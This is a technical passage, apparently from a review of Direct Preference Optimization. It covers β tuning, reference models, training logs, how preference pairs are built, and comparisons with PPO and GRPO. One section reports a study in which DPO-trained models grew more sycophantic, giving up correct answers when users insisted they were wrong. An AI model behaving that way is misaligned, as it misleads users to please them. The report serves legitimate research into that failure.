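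In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how far a model can move from its reference model before its performance suffers. They trained two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Llama 2, on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own and corrects the score for length. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, they also measured how often the chosen response had a higher implicit reward than the rejected one, and how often the policy gave it a higher probability.

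| β | Win rate, Mistral | Chosen has higher implicit reward, Mistral | Chosen is more probable, Mistral | Win rate, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | – | 43.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 76.6% | 70.4% | Degenerate text |

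The benchmark has only 804 prompts, so differences of a point or so may be noise. The drop at the smallest β values is clearer. The best β was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, and a value two to four times smaller gave worse results or unusable text.

At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked the responses correctly 72% of the time, but the policy itself gave the chosen response the higher probability only half the time. Lowering β narrowed this gap but also changed the probabilities of a few tokens drastically. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, and responses became longer, reaching about 75% more than their pre-DPO length at β = 0.01.

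The choice of β can also change which method scores higher. ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 14.7% on the same benchmark in a comparable setting. Zephyr, a well-known model trained by DPO with β at 0.1, scored 13.4%, but Liu, Liu and Cohan reached 16.3% by tuning β.

β's other role, as a multiplier of the gradient, works against the first. At the start the weight is 0.5, so each pair's gradient is proportional to β/2. Cutting β to a tenth makes the steps ten times smaller if the optimizer uses the gradient as it is. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with a fixed learning rate and four values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. The KL divergence was highest at 0.002, where it reached 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01. At the smallest β the policy hardly moved at all.

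Most people train with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This cancels much of the effect, which Kruzhilov found with AdamW only at very small β. At more usual values, a smaller β generally lets the policy move further.

### Why β does not fix the KL divergence

RLHF measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy just wrote. Suppose the policy writes a new response, to which it assigns a log-probability of −35 and the reference model assigns −60. With β at 0.1, RLHF subtracts 2.5 from that response's reward. DPO's loss doesn't include the response, because it isn't in the dataset.

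The log-ratios that DPO computes can't replace this measurement. They average −2 in the worked example, and a KL divergence can't be negative. To measure how far the policy has moved, developers have to sample responses from it and score them with both models, as Song and colleagues did when they compared DPO with HyPO.

The divergence is therefore a side effect of the data, β and the length of training. With only one label per pair, the margin can grow without limit, so a real run ends when the developer stops it. Lambert calls DPO's final KL distance "static" because the data and β determine the optimal policy and training moves directly to it, but this holds in theory, not in practice.

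Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes with seven values of β, using DPO and two related methods. Larger values of β led to smaller divergences. But at smaller values, the divergence of the 6.9-billion-parameter models kept growing during a single pass over the data. Most of these runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the pass and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, diverged much more than the larger ones at the same β. A value of β that works for one model and dataset may therefore not work for another.

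### The reference model and the SFT stage

The reference model provides a baseline that largely corrects for a response's length and unusual wording. Without it, the margin in the worked example would start at −0.2 instead of 0, because the chosen response starts out less probable. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried training Mistral without the reference model. The best win rate they got was 12.8%, with responses twice as long as those of the best DPO model.

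Ideally, the SFT model that serves as the reference also wrote the responses in the dataset, but the responses in public datasets often come from other models. If the original SFT model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a reference model with SFT on the chosen responses. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, recommends either running a light SFT stage before DPO or collecting pairs from the model itself.

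Even after training, the chosen response in the worked example has a probability of about $10^{-18}$, so the policy will almost never write it word for word. Training is useful because the same change in weights also raises the probability of similar responses, some of which the policy does write. If the responses in the dataset are very unlike the policy's own, training on them may have little effect on what the policy writes.

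A stronger reference model sometimes helps. When Liu, Liu and Cohan used Mistral's own, more capable instruction-tuned model as the reference, their Mistral model's win rate rose from 16.3% to 20.3%. The same reference lowered their Llama 2 model's win rate to 7.9%, below its score before DPO, and led to degenerate text at lower values of β. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the reference, the Llama 2 model improved slightly, and the Mistral model improved less than it did with its own SFT version as the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference model needs to be similar to the model being trained. The practical gain is doubtful, though, because the stronger Mistral model scored 20.6% by itself.

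Other methods update the reference model during training. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one of them, TR-DPO, is motivated by the loss flattening as margins grow, which may explain why performance rises and then falls. By default, Hugging Face's version mixes the model weights every 512 steps, taking 60% from the current policy and 40% from the old reference model. If it copied the policy completely, the margin in the worked example would return to 0 and the weight to 0.5. This gives training a fresh start, but β no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model. The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues describes a trade-off between stability and adaptability, and cites one study in which a changing reference model gave better results.

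### Settings and logs

Rafailov and colleagues used 64 pairs per step and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which they raised from zero over the first 150 steps. They set β to 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization. Hugging Face's DPO trainer also defaults to a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of the default in its general-purpose trainer. For adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained while the original model stays frozen, Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$. Thinking Machines gives a learning rate range of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ and also starts with a β of 0.1.

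Learning rates have to be low partly because log-probabilities add up over a response. If an update changes each token's log-probability by 0.1, the log-probability of a 300-token response changes by 30. With β at 0.1, that moves the margin by 3, enough to reduce a pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.047.

Training programs usually log the loss, the two implicit rewards, the margin, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Thinking Machines published an example from 8% of the way through a run, with a loss of 0.684, a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The loss is just below 0.693, as it should be this early in training. But the margin looks wrong, because the two rewards differ by about 0.021, ten times the logged value, and only the larger number is consistent with the loss. The program probably multiplied the margin by β twice.

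These logs help catch errors. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and the first loss isn't 0.693, something is wrong with the setup. A flat loss may mean that the learning rate or β is too low. The log-probability of the chosen response is also worth watching, because it can fall even while the margin grows.

Loss values can't be compared between runs with different β. A β of 0.05 with a log-ratio gap of 12 and a β of 0.1 with a gap of 6 both give a margin of 0.6, and so the same loss. Kruzhilov found two runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and whose win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the logged margin by β gives the log-ratio gap, which is easier to compare.

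Neither the loss nor the accuracy is a good guide to quality, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between either one and the win rate of a model trained with DPO. This casts doubt on the common practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A safer approach is to save several checkpoints, including some from the first quarter of training, and compare the responses they generate.

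## Where the pairs come from and what makes them useful

A model trained with DPO learns whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, intended or not. Most of the work in building a dataset goes into controlling those differences.

### From human labels to AI judges

In the original method, which comes from RLHF, people compare responses sampled from the SFT model. The policy therefore trains on text similar to what it generates, but the labeling is slow and expensive.

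Most later datasets use a strong language model as the judge. The best-known early example is UltraFeedback (2023). According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), UltraFeedback's judge scores four responses drawn at random from a pool of models. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. If the scores are 4.6, 4.5, 3.2 and 2.1, the rejected response is the one with 4.5 a third of the time, and in those cases the pair contains almost no information about quality.

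In *Apertus 1.5*, a paper on a family of open models from Swiss universities, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) keep this basic design but use more models and a different pairing rule. They took about 246,000 prompts from an existing preference dataset, threw away its responses and labels, and generated new responses with 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then acted as the judge, rating each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, they averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the most likely one. Exact ties are rare because this produces fractional scores, such as 4.4 when the judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5. The response with the highest average over the four qualities became the chosen one, and the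 response with the lowest became the rejected one.

### Which two responses to keep

Melikidze and colleagues compared rules for picking the two responses, using the same prompts and pool of 30 models for each rule. They trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3, and measured its average score on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. Before this training, the model scored 50.6%.

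| How the pair is picked | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 3.6 |
| Two that a reward model predicts to be among the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 |
| Highest against lowest score (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 |
| Predicted good against predicted bad (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 |

The three rules that produce large differences in quality did far better than the others. Pairing two strong answers gave the smallest gain in the table. Xu, Turki and colleagues cite this comparison of rules as finding MaxMin the strongest, but for DPO MaxMin came fourth, behind the fixed Qwen3 pair and two rules that Melikidze and colleagues designed themselves.

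Much of the fixed pair's lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 8.3 points on average and the fixed pair 7.7, a difference too small to matter. The fixed pair also did badly as training data for a separate reward model, which gained 10 points on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 28 when trained on random pairs.

### The delta learning hypothesis

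It is surprising that pairs no one has judged work at all. To explain this, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the gap in quality within a pair, the delta, even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes.

Their simplest test replaced quality with something they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. They then trained it on responses with only two or three:

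| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired outputs and far beyond any example, until nearly every word was a heading. The controls with reversed and equal pairs rule out preference training in general as the cause.

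A second test used real differences in quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the model could already produce. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

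The most practical test compared pairs from two small models with the Tülu 3 preference data. To build the Tülu 3 data, large models such as Llama 3.1 70B wrote responses to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. The Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before DPO. DPO raised this average to 63.0 with the original data and 63.4 with the Qwen pairs, even though Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5.

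A pair's usefulness depends on how good its responses are, as well as on the gap between them. Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the model being trained, helped less than expected from the gap. Training on pairs of responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the model being trained worse, and both responses lost probability during these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the harm came from lowering the probability of rejected responses that were much better than those of the model being trained.

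They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a single vector. A student trains to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse teacher's. Each teacher's vector points partly towards the correct answer and partly in a wrong direction. Subtracting the worse teacher's vector from the better one's leaves a vector that points at least partly towards the correct answer. The teachers' errors remain in the difference, but with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's errors. A moderate amount of training therefore helps for most pairs of teachers, even if the student is already better than both, while too much training fits the student to the teachers' errors.

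*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes using this idea at scale, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This shows that training on a contrast can still help when imitation no longer does. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so the test does not show that a model can learn from weaker ones. *Olmo 3* suggests that SFT failed because the model had already trained on better examples.

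### Wrong labels

Model size only roughly indicates which response is better. When Geng and colleagues relabeled their best dataset with GPT-4o, its labels matched the size rule, which prefers the larger model's response, on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, so changing nearly a fifth of the labels made little difference.

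Random labeling errors do limited damage early in training, as long as most labels are correct. All pairs start with the same weight, so if 20% of labels are wrong at random, they cancel a quarter of the push from the other 80%. The remaining push is in the right direction and 60% as strong as it would be with perfect labels. The wrong labels matter more later in training, as their pairs gain weight.

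Conservative DPO, which Lambert lists among the early variants, allows for wrong labels in the loss. The developer picks a number ε, the assumed chance that any label is wrong, and trains on a mixture of the given label and its opposite. With $u$ for the margin, the loss for one pair is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) \;-\; \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

Ordinary DPO is the case ε = 0. In the gradient, the pair's weight changes from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(-u) - \varepsilon$. With ε at 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, and is negative beyond it, so training reduces larger margins.

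Conservative DPO limits overconfidence but does not identify the wrong labels. A mislabeled pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.953 under ordinary DPO and 0.853 under the conservative version, so it still pushes the model strongly toward the worse response. The method also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, though a judge is more likely to make a mistake when comparing two similar responses than when comparing a good one with a terrible one.

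### Ties

If people would choose one response over the other with probability γ, the ideal margin is $\log\big(\gamma/(1-\gamma)\big)$. For two equally good responses, γ is 0.5 and the ideal margin is zero, so the policy should keep the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. But when a pair has only one label, that label must mark one response as better, and DPO then raises the margin as if the preference were real.

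Developers usually discard tied pairs, in which neither response is clearly better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the Llama 3 developers dropped pairs with similar responses and that the Qwen2 developers paired only the best and worst of several samples. To test whether this is necessary, Chen and colleagues had a translation model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model, as the formula predicts. Results were similar for summarization, where about 15% of the pairs counted as ties.

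Their alternative is to give the loss a third outcome. In one version, based on a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper, a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(u - \alpha)$$

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the two responses' probabilities of winning from 1. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.1, so at a margin of zero each response wins with probability 0.25 and the two tie with probability 0.5. On pairs labeled as ties, training pulls the margin towards zero instead of raising it. With this loss, tied pairs no longer reduced performance, so developers could keep judgments they had already paid for, provided someone had recorded the ties.

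### Learning the wrong difference

Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?" The rejected response gives the answer as six. The chosen response gives eight, but it also opens with a bold heading and adds two sentences about how spiders differ from insects. The label is meant to reward the correct number.

The policy can reduce the loss by making "eight" more probable relative to "six", or by making headings and extra explanation more probable. The first change involves only one token in each response. If it opens a gap of 4 between the two log-ratios, then with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.4 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. If the second change raises the log-probability of 40 tokens by 0.5 each, the gap is 20, the margin is 2 and the loss falls to 0.127, even if "eight" is no more probable relative to "six". The pair's weight is then only 0.12, so further training on it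 does little to correct the fact.

This pair doesn't show which difference was intended. Other pairs have to show that, such as ones where a short correct answer was chosen over a long wrong one. They can't do so if the chosen responses in the dataset are nearly always longer.

Pairs from two fixed models are especially prone to this fault. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a stylistic habit predicts the label in such data. If the chosen model has the habit in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, guessing from the habit alone is right with probability

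$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time, regardless of quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not weaken this correlation. With many models, the output from the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the label less well.

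Curci and colleagues measured the effect in real pairs:

| Source of pairs (chosen over rejected) | Chosen response is longer | Median difference, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models with an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The OLMo 2 pairs have no length bias, but their chosen and rejected responses still differ in style. On answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, separated chosen from rejected responses well for one OLMo 2 pairing and perfectly for another pair of models.

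The trained models also did worse without a judge. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judged data, but lost an average of 0.1 across several runs that each used pairs from two fixed models. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, but the judged data still gave much better results.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues and with Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, in which the fixed Qwen3 pair did well. Curci and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies used different models and prompts, and Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic clues to see whether performance recovered. At the least, a fixed pair that works well for one model may do nothing for another.

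The accidental difference can also be invisible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, then had the user insist that the answer was wrong. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Its DPO data consisted of about 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 judged pairs from many models and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The rate was 35% after training on the Qwen3 pairs alone and 0.6% after training on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

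Almost nothing in the data resembles the test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none with a sycophantic reply. But one source model, Qwen3 32B, gives in about 22 times as often as the other, Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 further pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect examples had little effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Even a careful reading of the pairs would not have caught it, but testing the two source models for unwanted behavior before using them might have.

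### Responses from the policy itself

On-policy data avoids some of these problems, because both responses come from the model being trained and differ less in general style. It also includes the model's own mistakes. For example, a model might give the wrong unit in 30% of its physics answers. Pairs written by other models may never contain that mistake, in which case DPO does not directly train the model to avoid it. If the model writes several answers of its own, some will have the right unit and some the wrong one, and a judge can pair them. The model also already has a fair chance of writing the chosen response.

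The evidence that on-policy responses are necessary is weaker than this argument suggests. The Tülu 3 preference data includes responses from the model being trained and from other models, and it brought the SFT model to 63.0 in Geng and colleagues' tests. Their Qwen 2.5 pairs, which include no on-policy responses, brought it to 63.4. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the judge and the quality of the chosen responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, but it does show that a model can gain just as much without it.

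### Drawing new pairs as the model improves

On-policy responses go out of date as the model trains, because it stops making its old mistakes and may develop new ones. Iterative DPO therefore alternates between generating pairs and training on them. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical version. The developers first trained on a fixed dataset, then ran two more rounds in which the latest model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, a reward model picked a pair from them, and DPO trained on the result.

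Online DPO generates new pairs for every batch. Xu, Turki and colleagues used it for both Apertus models. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 responses to each prompt, a 27-billion-parameter judge scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. The same procedure made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so they trained that model on the fixed dataset first. With both stages, its average rose from 55.3% to 61.2%.

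Online DPO brings back the sampling loop that DPO was designed to remove. For the smaller model, one pass over about 243,000 prompts with 12 responses each produces 2.9 million responses, and that run used a third of its machines only for judging them. Online DPO keeps the same loss and still needs no value function, but the amount of computation it needs is much closer to that of RLHF than the original method's was.

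Several methods try to generate fewer responses. *OPTune* (2024) proposes generating new responses only for the prompts whose current responses score lowest. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores alone are a poor guide to which pairs are useful. A pair with a large gap in quality adds almost nothing to training if the policy already ranks it correctly, because its weight in the gradient is then close to zero.

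DOTA, a method from Zhang and colleagues, estimates how large a gradient each pair would produce. An exact calculation would need both the policy and the reference model, but Zhang and colleagues show that the reference model's contribution is negligible in online training, where the two models stay close together. Their measure, preference perplexity, therefore uses only the policy's probabilities for the two responses. DOTA first uses this measure to pick a small subset of promising prompts, then generates responses only for those. Earlier selection methods generated pairs for every prompt and then discarded most of them, which saved training time but not generation time.

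On two datasets and 13 tasks, DOTA cut total compute to about a third for Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen3 models, with no loss in performance. One risk is that mislabeled pairs also produce large gradients, so a method that selects for large gradients may include more mislabeled pairs when the judge is unreliable.

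## How well it works compared with reinforcement learning

Online DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity, so it is worthwhile only if training on fresh responses produces better models. The first experiments, in 2023, gave little reason to expect this, because models trained with DPO on fixed datasets matched or beat models trained with PPO. In most later tests, better-tuned reinforcement learning beat DPO, often by small margins.

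### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the simplest, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, used in place of human judges, picked the better response in each training pair and scored the trained models. The true reward was therefore known, which is never the case with human preferences.

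Any method can get more reward by moving further from the reference model, so Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence from that model. They measured both every 100 training steps across 22 runs with different settings. DPO got the most reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of a reward model's estimates. That version had the same objective as DPO and better information, so it probably lost because PPO optimized the objective badly.

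The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model and used the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of GPT-4's comparisons with human-written ones, and PPO's won 57%. At higher temperatures, which add randomness, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less.

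Volunteers also compared the two methods directly and preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, in 58% of 272 responses. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 64%. GPT-4 judged the same comparison and chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it didn't, so the wording of the prompt changed the winner. With the prompt that mentioned conciseness, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

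For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending with a preferred and a rejected response. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 rated above the preferred ones in the dataset. But this task had no proper PPO baseline, because the researchers couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in, they used "best of 128", which samples 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

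The DPO and PPO models trained to summarize Reddit posts also summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had trained on. Both usually lost to the reference summaries, but DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%, a larger gap than on Reddit posts.

None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 did most of the judging. The weak PPO baselines are a more serious problem, because PPO is notoriously hard to set up well.

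### Better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much PPO's settings matter. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases that check each program automatically. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
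| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| … with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| … and larger batches | 42.3% |
| … and a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better a response did than expected, and normalization puts these estimates on a common scale. Without the three changes, PPO cut the starting model's score by more than half, and that result alone would have suggested that PPO doesn't work for code.

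On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to zero. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, so its score looks more like the result of a collapsed run than a fair measure of the method. But with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved slightly fewer of the introductory APPS problems than SFT alone (29.4% against 30.0%).

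In dialogue, PPO's settings mattered much less. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. DPO scored 0.611, PPO without the three changes scored 0.706, and fully tuned PPO scored 0.718. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tuned PPO model won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

Their safety experiments suggest that much of DPO's disadvantage came from a mismatch between the model and its data. After general SFT, PPO made 99.5% of Llama 2 7B's responses safe, compared with 55.4% for DPO. Extra SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. With four rounds of iterative DPO, the model reached 99.9%, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

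Xu and colleagues' largest gaps were on code and safety. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested a wider range of skills. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and gave both methods exactly the same preference pairs from each of five datasets. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8:

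| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Its largest lead was 2.9 points, in coding, but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

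The dataset affected performance far more than the algorithm did. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5, well below the SFT model, to 61.0. Better reward models helped PPO only slightly. With UltraFeedback, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because its score on school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%.

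### Fixed data against fresh samples

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in its use of fresh responses, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by comparing ordinary DPO and online DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simplified relative of PPO.

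GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Because the average comes from the group, GRPO needs no value function.

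Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the mathematics runs, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem. In the chat runs, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair contained the best and the worst. Their semi-online version of DPO generated responses with a copy of the model that they updated only every few training steps.

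| Training | Correct on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO improved results a great deal but scored well below every method that trained on fresher responses. Its pairs also came from the model itself, but only from the version before training, so outdated responses are the most likely cause of the gap. With fresh responses, DPO did as well as GRPO in mathematics and somewhat better in chat. The chat results warrant some caution because the online models learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher, although AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

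In mathematics, the responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. Updating the copy that generated them only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it at every step. In chat, the same interval made training too unstable with the settings tested.

These results seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that iterative DPO made models worse at programming, even with test cases to check every answer. One possible reason is how the two groups handled problems that the model always got wrong. Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which might be very unlike anything the model would write, while Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems.

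Smaller tests from 2026 gave mixed results. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two losses for training a language model that writes plans for another agent to carry out. The agent succeeded on 21% of instructions with the DPO planner and 18% with the GRPO planner, but the DPO planner left only nine fewer instructions unsolved. *HARGO* (2026), a paper on training models for high-performance computing, reports that DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, both did poorly on its tasks.

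### Why fresh samples help

The advantage of online training is puzzling at first, because the new samples come with no new human judgments. RLHF trains its reward model on the same pairs that DPO would use, and the model then scores new samples by extrapolating from those pairs.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several explanations for that gap. They used the same loss for online and offline runs, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. A large preference model judged the outputs in place of humans. On all four datasets, online training generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak win rate, even though only the offline runs were tuned extensively. These results may not carry over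 exactly to DPO.

Online training's advantage does not seem to come only from a wider variety of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained an offline model on the shuffled pairs. If variety were the explanation, this model should have matched the online one. It came close on the Chatbot Arena data but improved little on the other three datasets.

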